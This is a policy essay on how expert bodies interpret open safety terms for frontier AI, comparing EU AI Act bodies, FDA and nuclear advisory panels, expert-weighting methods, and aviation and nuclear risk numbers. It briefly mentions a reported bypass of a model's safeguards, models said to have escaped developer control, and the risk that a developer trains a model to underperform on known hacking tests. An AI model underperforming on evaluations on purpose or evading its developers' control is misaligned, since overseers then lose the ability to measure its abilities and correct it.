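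The fixed dates are better than the original proposal in one respect. If a law starts only when its guidance is ready, a company that dislikes the law can delay it by prolonging the argument over the guidance. The subject is difficult enough to explain the delay at JTC 21, so there's no need to suppose that anyone there did this. But fixed dates remove the temptation only if companies believe that legislators won't move them again.

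The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself instead, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers on the committee. They advised members on what the Act requires but had no vote and no part in the drafting.

A dispute over secrecy added to the committee's difficulties. Corporate Europe Observatory, which argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. The Commission said it had no such documents and that the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also said that industry naturally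 plays a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies will use the standards.

Without the affiliations, outsiders can't check either account. A consultant may also count as independent while working for a technology company. CEN and CENELEC let the public comment on finished drafts, and small businesses and trade unions hold some leading positions on the committee, but readers of the final text can't see who argued for which wording. The European Ombudsman's office announced on 27 November that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

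### The scientific panel

The AI Act's Scientific Panel is closer to a conventional expert committee. It can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. It must include at least one expert from each EU country and each participating associated country, and at least 80 per cent of its members must come from these countries. No more than three members may share a nationality. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the other criteria, including up-to-date expertise and independence from AI providers.

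Panel members may not be employed by or have a contract with an AI model provider while they serve, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and they publish declarations of interest. Most work at universities. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald as members, and both chaired working groups for the Code. They know the reasoning behind the Code, but they may be asked to judge whether text they helped write has worked.

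The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risk, helps develop tests and templates, and can alert the Office to a dangerous model. It must publish its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential business information, but the Office doesn't have to follow them. Unlike the Seville group or JTC 21, the panel has no single document to finish, so what it writes depends on what the Office asks and what its members propose.

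Applications to join the AI Act scientific panel closed in September 2025, but the European Commission didn't appoint the members until 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In October, the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control and suggested questions for the Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. At the panel's November meeting, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no published opinion. The questions may be useful, but other developers can't use them as guidance.

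| Body | Who writes the text | Time taken | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seville working group on power stations | Bureau staff, with governments, industry and environmental groups | Almost 6 years | Binds permit authorities |
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs, after comments from participants | About 9 months | Companies may rely on it, but without a presumption |
| JTC 21, first standard | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | About 3 years | Presumption of conformity |
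| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | No opinion announced after 6 months | Advice |

### American proposals

The United States has no equivalent body with a legal duty to interpret safety terms for frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains that the government is already preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal regulator that would set binding minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle.

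American biologists already use guidance from two federal health agencies that defines four biosafety levels, which match safeguards to hazards. Level 1 laboratories handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, while level 4 laboratories handle some of the deadliest viruses behind sealed barriers. A laboratory can look up the recommended level for many microbes and then the equipment that level requires.

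Under ARI's plan, each developer would write its own thresholds for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, based on a model's behaviour or test results. It would also state how it would respond when a model crossed one. The regulator would decide whether the thresholds and safeguards met the federal minimum, using developers' published commitments, independent research, its own inspections and technical analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department.

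The regulator can start from the developer's draft, but ARI insists that "input is different from authorship". Under its plan, if one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle, rather than setting the minimum at the average of what companies do. The Seville groups learn from the cleanest plants in a similar way, but ARI wouldn't limit the regulator to what companies had already shown to be feasible.

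OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker role for government. Developers would eventually have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release. CAISI would evaluate the models and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

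Under this plan, CAISI would also write common standards for outside assessors, which could develop into general guidance. Its recommendations about a particular model would remain advice, which a company could reject if it was prepared to defend the decision publicly. Having to defend it might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but the agency in the example clause would need the power to refuse a license.

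### What makes guidance usable

Applicants need guidance that includes the reasons for its tests. Suppose nine experts interpret "substantial" in the example clause and write that a model gives substantial help if novices get materially further with it than with a search engine. A developer could design an experiment from that sentence, but it leaves out why the experts chose novices.

An expert group might recommend a trial with novices because there are far more novices than trained chemists, so help for novices adds the most potential attackers. If the guidance includes that reason, a developer that plans to sell its model only to chemical companies could see that it doesn't fit its case. The agency could see this too, and might ask for a trial with chemists instead. Without the reason, the developer could run the novice trial, pass, and claim to have followed the guidance in full.

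The agency also benefits from knowing whether the experts agreed. Two of the nine might have preferred to test chemists from the start, because a chemist may lack only one step, which a model could supply. If the guidance records that view and the evidence for it, the agency knows where its advice is weakest and which experiment to fund next. The Seville documents record such disagreements as "split views". The Code gives some reasons in its recitals but doesn't record who disagreed with the final text, and JTC 21's confidentiality rules keep most of the debate private.

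Recording dissent has two drawbacks. A company that fails the novice trial could quote the minority view in court, and members may be less willing to agree if they can publish their own view. The Seville rule that dissenters must supply evidence reduces both problems, because it excludes objections based only on the objector's own costs.

Finally, the guidance needs a date for review. The EU aims to update its industrial conclusions about every eight years. That would be far too slow for a comparison with search engines, because search engines now contain AI models too. The experts could promise to review their guidance on "substantial" every year, and sooner if a new kind of model made the trial obsolete. They should also say whether the old guidance expires or stays in force if they miss the date, since applicants are left with an undefined term again if it expires, and the agency may keep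 accepting a test that no longer detects the danger if it doesn't.

ARI would let the old minimum continue and forbid any later version from giving the public a lower margin of safety. This would stop companies from weakening the requirements at each review. It could also make experts reluctant to adopt a promising but unproven safeguard, because they might never be able to remove it. ARI would still let the regulator relax a technical requirement if advances in safety kept the public equally well protected. The experts would then have to measure that protection, which is harder than specifying which safeguard a company must use.

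## How an expert body decides a single application

Even with good guidance, somebody has to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough. Licensing systems often split this decision, called the determination, between a panel of experts, who report their assessment of the application, and an official, who has the legal power to grant or refuse it. The official usually doesn't have to follow the panel's advice.

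### From dossier to appeal

Suppose a developer applies under the example clause. It submits a dossier with a safety case, the results of the novice trial that the guidance recommends, and a description of the safeguards, and it gives the agency access to the model. The agency also needs the failed and abandoned tests, because a developer that ran ten trials and submitted the best three would make its model look safer than it is.

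Agency staff check the dossier, write their own assessment and draft questions for a panel of nine experts. The panel can catch a mistake in the argument just by reading, but it may miss a badly run test. It should therefore be able to demand raw transcripts, question the developer's engineers and commission its own attacks on the safeguards. This takes time, so the rule for a missed deadline matters. Under the American drug law of 1938, a firm could start selling its drug if the agency missed the 60-day deadline, so delay favoured the applicant.

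The members then discuss the questions and either vote or agree on a text. The written finding should answer each question, identify the evidence that decided it and record any dissent, because a vote count alone does little to help a developer fix its model or to guide the next applicant.

The authority can then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In *Certified Safe*, a successful applicant receives a "model deployment card" setting out how it may deploy the model, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. A developer whose application is refused can usually ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an appeal board or a court. People who might be harmed by a wrongly granted licence often find it harder to appeal, though the farm owner at Kalkar managed to sue. If only applicants can appeal, an agency worried about appeals has more reason to avoid wrongful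 refusals than wrongful approvals.

### How the question can settle the answer

Suppose the nine members privately estimate the chance that the model gives substantial help toward a mass-casualty weapon at 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The agency could ask them any of these questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the applicant shown, with at least 95 per cent probability, that the model gives no substantial help? | 3 | 6 | Refusal |
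| Is it more likely than not that the model gives no substantial help? | 9 | 0 | Licence |
| Has the agency's staff shown that the model probably gives substantial help? | 0 | 9 | Licence |

The members hold the same opinions in every row. The burden of proof also determines how an undecided member's vote counts. If the applicant has to prove its case, an "uncertain" vote has the same effect as a "no", but if the agency has to prove danger, that vote helps the applicant.

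Splitting a question into parts can also change the result. Suppose three members think the applicant meets both conditions in the example clause, three think it meets only the condition about help, and three only the condition about safeguards. If the panel votes on each condition separately, the applicant wins both votes 6 to 3 and gets its licence. If the panel votes on whether the applicant meets the whole clause, it loses 6 to 3. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. An agency should choose between the two methods before it knows how the members lean.

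In July 2007, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 20 to 3 that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 that it should stay on the market. The votes are compatible, since a risky drug can still be worth having and some members doubted the data. But if the FDA had asked only one of the questions, it would have received a much simpler answer.

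### The reactor committee

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's outside reviewers are the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists. The commission's staff first review a reactor application and write a safety evaluation. A subcommittee then questions the staff and the applicant, largely in public. The full committee discusses its conclusions and sends the commission a letter, to which members can add their own comments. The committee usually has to judge whether there is reasonable assurance that the reactor won't put the public at undue risk, so it has to interpret two open terms, "reasonable assurance" and "undue risk".

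In 1956 the committee concluded that there wasn't enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor planned near Detroit, could operate there without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a construction permit anyway and initially withheld the committee's report. The next year Congress gave the committee permanent legal status and required it to review reactor applications and publish its reports. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public. The committee hadn't predicted that accident, but it had been right that too little was known to be sure the reactor was safe.

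Its review of NuScale's small reactor shows what a second set of experts can find. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. In March 2020 the committee pointed out that, after an emergency shutdown, water would boil off, leave its boron behind and condense elsewhere. If enough of that diluted water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction might restart. NuScale changed the design to mix more boron into the returning water. The committee still worried about what operators might do while recovering from an accident, but it supported certification that summer and left some questions for later applications.

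In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the commission to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee's licence reviews were to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. An executive order can't repeal the committee's statutory duty to review applications, but it can limit how much the members examine.

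A reasonable argument for that limit is that the staff have already examined every part of the design, so a committee that reviews familiar pumps and valves again adds cost and delay. But somebody has to decide what is novel before the committee has looked. The boron problem came from well-understood chemistry in an unfamiliar layout, and an official skimming a list of topics could have classed it as routine.

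### The drug committees

The FDA sends some drug applications to panels of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives. The agency and the company publish briefing documents, present their evidence and answer questions, and members of the public can speak. Panel members normally cast their advisory votes at the same time, so that they don't influence one another, and then explain them.

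*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from 22 per cent of its panels' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the panel. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that it departed from only 12 per cent of votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency granted approval after 97 per cent of favourable votes on new drugs and about a third of unfavourable ones. The studies covered different periods and counted decisions differently, so they don't establish whether the agency is generally stricter or more lenient than its advisers. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the votes influenced the agency, because the panels and the agency saw the same evidence.

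The agency's most notorious departure concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease made by Biogen. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. Further data then suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial, Study 302, but not in its twin, Study 301. Biogen applied for approval, and the agency put it to a panel in November 2020. These were the votes:

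| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller study support its effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the disease's biology? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

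Members objected to the first question, which asked them to ignore a failed trial of the same drug. The agency had also written its briefing document jointly with Biogen, although its own statistician disagreed with the favourable assessment in a separate review.

In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, provided it later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Here the measurement was the reduction in amyloid. The panel had voted on whether the drug affected the disease's biology, but the FDA had not asked it whether removing amyloid would probably help patients. By switching criteria after the meeting, the agency avoided directly contradicting the panel's votes, but it had no advice from the panel on the question that decided the approval.

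Three advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged about $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation found the approval process "rife with irregularities". In January 2024, before completing the confirmatory trial, Biogen announced that it would give up the drug. An AI agency could avoid the procedural mistake by going back to the panel whenever it wants to rely on a different criterion.

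### Combining the judgements

A vote doesn't record how confident each expert is. If the licence requires 95 per cent confidence that a model is safe, an expert who is 94 per cent confident and one who is 10 per cent confident both vote no. Experts who discuss an application until they reach a consensus can explain their doubts and correct one another, but a senior or talkative member may dominate. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) gave members of small groups different facts about candidates for a student election. The best candidate was obvious only if members pooled their facts, and most groups chose someone else.

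Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange information without the social pressure. Experts send anonymous estimates to a coordinator, who circulates a summary and sometimes their reasons. The experts then revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. In an early study by Dalkey and Helmer (1963), seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360.

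People may converge because they move toward the majority, so convergence doesn't prove accuracy. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments that also measured accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of first estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in 5, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so the advantage may be smaller for specialists assessing a new technology.

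Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have done well on similar questions. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each one, the expert gives a low number that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle number, and a high number that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over many questions, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the low number, 45 per cent between the low and middle numbers, 45 per cent between the middle and high numbers, and 5 per cent above the high number.

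The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those proportions as badly as this expert did, or worse. With N questions, expected shares pᵢ and actual shares sᵢ, it is approximately:

> calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

Here χ² is the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to compare observed and expected counts. An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies calibration by an information score that rewards narrow ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

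Suppose three experts answer ten such questions before they assess the invented applicant. The agency counts help as "substantial" if the model raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and it will refuse a licence if the chance of substantial help exceeds 10 per cent. The calibration cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True values below range, lower half, upper half, above range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance of substantial help |
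|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 73% | 15% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 27% | 5% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% | 1% |

A plain average of the experts' estimates puts the chance at 7 per cent, which is low enough for the applicant to get its licence. Cooke's weights put it at about 12 per cent, which is too high. Expert C gave the most reassuring estimate and the narrowest ranges, but six of that expert's ten ranges missed the true value.

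The evidence for the method is encouraging but disputed. Cooke's method chooses weights to fit the test questions, so a fair comparison has to set some of those questions aside and check the combined forecast against them. Robert Clemen (2008) did this for 14 past studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke (2017) used a more thorough form of the same check on 33 later studies and found that performance weights won in 26. Cooke invented the method, though the data are open to other researchers.

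For AI, the harder problem is finding relevant test questions. An expert who can predict the results of last year's hacking tests may know little about whether a novice could grow a virus. An agency could ask panel members to predict the results of unpublished laboratory trials before showing them the answers, and build a record of their accuracy over several applications. This method improves only the estimates, so the agency still has to decide how much risk to accept.

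### The European panel's alerts

The AI Act's Scientific Panel has no applications to vote on, but it can start an inquiry. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

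The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, or classify it as having systemic risk, which triggers the stricter duties. If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower threshold than "high confidence", which makes sense for a warning that only leads to an investigation. But nobody has to prove the model safe during the inquiry, and the Commission can decline to act on an alert. The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts yet.

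### The American decisions of summer 2026

The American government had no published criteria or outside panel when it blocked or delayed the release of AI models from two companies in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out.

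A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the national security concern.

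The concern was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Administration officials told FOX Business that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version, and that Anthropic hadn't taken requests for a fix seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes.

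Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account of the danger. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could get everything the bypass gave them elsewhere. As with "substantial" in the example clause, how dangerous the bypass was depends on what it is compared with. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected Anthropic's comparison or never made one.

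Anthropic defended the model, while the officials complained largely about the company's attitude. An agency might reasonably consider whether a developer fixes problems quickly, but the developer needs to know beforehand that this will count in the decision.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. By 27 June most of the agencies involved had agreed that Fable 5 could return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government lifted the controls three days later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that this followed security commitments by Anthropic, which had promised earlier government access to its most capable models, rapid warnings about new bypasses, and staff and computing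 power for joint research. Without a written finding, another developer can't know whether the filter, the promises or the negotiations led to the decision.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that the model's abilities were "Mythos-like" and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The only written threshold anyone cited publicly was OpenAI's own. The company said the model hadn't reached its "critical" level for hacking,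 because in tests on Firefox and Chrome it found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one.

After more testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A source described this as a green light, but a White House official told Axios in another *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

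### Licensing without a licence

The clause on mandatory licensing that the official cited from the executive order says only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. Elsewhere, the White House left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and one of those powers was probably the basis for the order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

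OpenAI could therefore formally refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It worries mainly that an administration could use secret, unreviewable decisions to reward allies and punish opponents. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models.

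Criticism also came from people closer to the administration. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. If that is right, officials would have had to work out the criteria before they could publish them.

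The government finished its framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The framework itself isn't classified, but the tests and thresholds are. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for the framework's release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement.

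Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train a model to do badly on known hacking tasks, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. But neither risk is a reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes, what kind of evidence counts or how to challenge a mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while government agencies keep the final decision. The national standards institute, NIST, would publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. The research centres take no money from AI developers, but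 many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could more easily resist pressure from a company than from the government.

Other proposals would need a statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends evaluations before and after release and a clearly defined procedure for pausing a deployment. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

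None of these proposals specifies how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has begun drafting an answer with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each bypass on four criteria: how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily someone could find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score close to zero on the first criterion. The draft doesn't include a score at which a government should act, and the companies writing it sell the models it would keep on the market. A public panel could use the same four criteria, set the threshold itself and explain its choice before the next model is released.

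## How an open term becomes a number

American officials judged the safeguards of Fable 5 in June 2026 without any published threshold. The regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors also began by judging case by case, but over several decades they attached numbers to their main safety terms. The process usually has five stages, and each one depends on something that must exist first:

| Stage | What must exist first |
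|---|---|
| Case-by-case judgement | An authority with the power to decide, and experts who understand the evidence |
| Precedent | Written reasons, and cases similar enough to compare |
| Guidance | A causal model, meaning an account of how failures lead to harm |
| Agreed measurement | A repeatable test that gives different testers about the same answer |
| Pass mark | Incident data that link the measurement to harm, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable |

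Suppose the agency, applying the word "substantial" in the example clause, refuses one model because it corrected novices' mistakes in the laboratory and licenses another because it only repeated textbook material. If the agency publishes its reasons, the next applicant can argue that its own model is more like the one that passed. To turn the two decisions into guidance, experts have to explain why correcting mistakes matters more than supplying facts, so they need a theory of what usually stops novices. Testers then need a laboratory task that gives similar results whoever runs it. Deciding which score is too high also requires knowing how scores relate to attacks.

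Data alone can't settle the pass mark either. Engineers can estimate how many people would die under a given limit and what a stricter one would cost, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

Regulators sometimes skip stages. An agency can pick a number before anyone knows how the measured quantity relates to harm, and that number will look as exact as one based on decades of accident records.

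### Aviation: one in a billion

Early airworthiness codes specified design details. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives the example of a requirement to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Such rules suited simple aircraft in which one system's failure rarely affected another. In the early 1960s manufacturers introduced automatic landing systems, which had many more connections between parts. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, followed. Regulators could no longer list every safe design, so they set objectives and left designers to show that they had met them.

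American law now requires that any failure condition that would be catastrophic, typically one that destroys the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The number for that phrase is one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule derives it as follows:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems, such as controls and electrics, caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
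3. A new design should be no worse than that, so all its catastrophic system failures together may occur at most once per 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic, so each may occur at most once per billion hours.

Regulators added the last step for convenience. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British aviation authority had set the combined limit of one in 10 million for Concorde, but found it onerous to analyse every hazard and add up the results. It therefore assumed no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. An engineer working on the brakes could then check one failure without waiting for colleagues to analyse the rest of the aircraft.

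Vincent starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, or four per 10 million from systems. To improve on that, regulators chose a limit of one per 10 million. The European account arrives at the same limit, but there it preserves the existing level of safety, while in Vincent's account it requires a fourfold improvement. Regulators therefore got only a rough idea of what was achievable from the accident records, and chose a convenient power of ten.

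Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so applicants calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If the pilot loses control only when two separate computers fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. As with stacked AI safeguards, the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore expects applicants to look for single events that could cause both failures, such as a burst tyre that damages neighbouring equipment or a maintenance mistake repeated on each computer.

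The same method gives limits for less serious failures:

| Effect of the failure | Permitted probability | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: possible injuries, much smaller safety margins | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

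The one-in-a-billion figure has stayed the same since the FAA first adopted this approach in September 1982, in guidance that had only three classes of probability. The FAA revised the guidance in 1988, when American and European regulators aligned their requirements, and again on 30 August 2024, three days after it published a new version of the underlying rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

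The regulation still defines an extremely improbable failure in words, as one that nobody expects to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. One in a billion appears only in the guidance, which applicants may ignore if they can show compliance another way. The FAA also allows some rounding, so it can accept a calculated result of three in a billion.

The verbal definition and the number can also conflict. If all the aircraft of a popular type fly 100 million hours between them, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once. If 100 different possible failures are each at the limit, the expected number of accidents is 10, which is hard to reconcile with the verbal definition, under which no such failure is expected. The number fitted the definition better for a small fleet like Concorde's. The FAA deals with this partly by treating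 the number as a tool for analysing designs, and it explicitly says that the number is not a target for accident rates.

Several other requirements keep applicants from relying on the calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough. The FAA couldn't define suitable scenarios for the effects of failures in evacuation equipment because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

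The most important exception for AI is design mistakes, including software errors. Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out, but a programming error is either there or not, and testers can't try every state of a complex program. For such systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which the developer specifies, checks and documents the software more rigorously as the consequences of failure get worse. So aviation's safety number, the best known of any industry, does not cover software, the part of the aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

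Regulators have since extended the number to aircraft other than those it was derived for. The European aviation regulator planned to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. An air taxi may not have 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and it has no accident record comparable to that of airliners. Vincent also complains that nobody systematically checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain true while an aircraft is in service, although modern aircraft could supply the data cheaply.

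### Nuclear power: a thousandth of other risks

American nuclear regulators started from a judgement about what risk was fair to a reactor's neighbours. They could already estimate that risk with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 by a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team traced chains of failures through two plants and estimated how often each chain would damage the reactor and harm the public.

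After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised an explicit policy on how safe reactors should be. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed numerical goals in 1980. The commission consulted on a draft in 1982, began trying out a version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

The policy has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Their risk to society should be no worse than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. The commission then gave "significant" a number. A plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either its neighbours' risk of dying soon after an accident or their risk of dying of cancer.

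A plant's owner can't measure either risk directly, because severe accidents are too rare. The commission and its staff therefore developed limits on two events that come earlier in the chain of events. "Core damage" means the fuel overheats enough to break down. A "large early release" means a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away.

Commission staff set out the connection in a 2007 study of licensing for future reactors, using pessimistic estimates for the Surry plant in Virginia:

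| | Early death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours considered | Within 1 mile | Within 10 miles |
| Their yearly risk from other causes | About 5 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Event that the working limit covers | Large early release | Core damage |
| Working limit per reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
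| Average neighbour's chance of death if it happens | About 3 in 100 | About 4 in 1,000 |
| Resulting yearly risk to the neighbour | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

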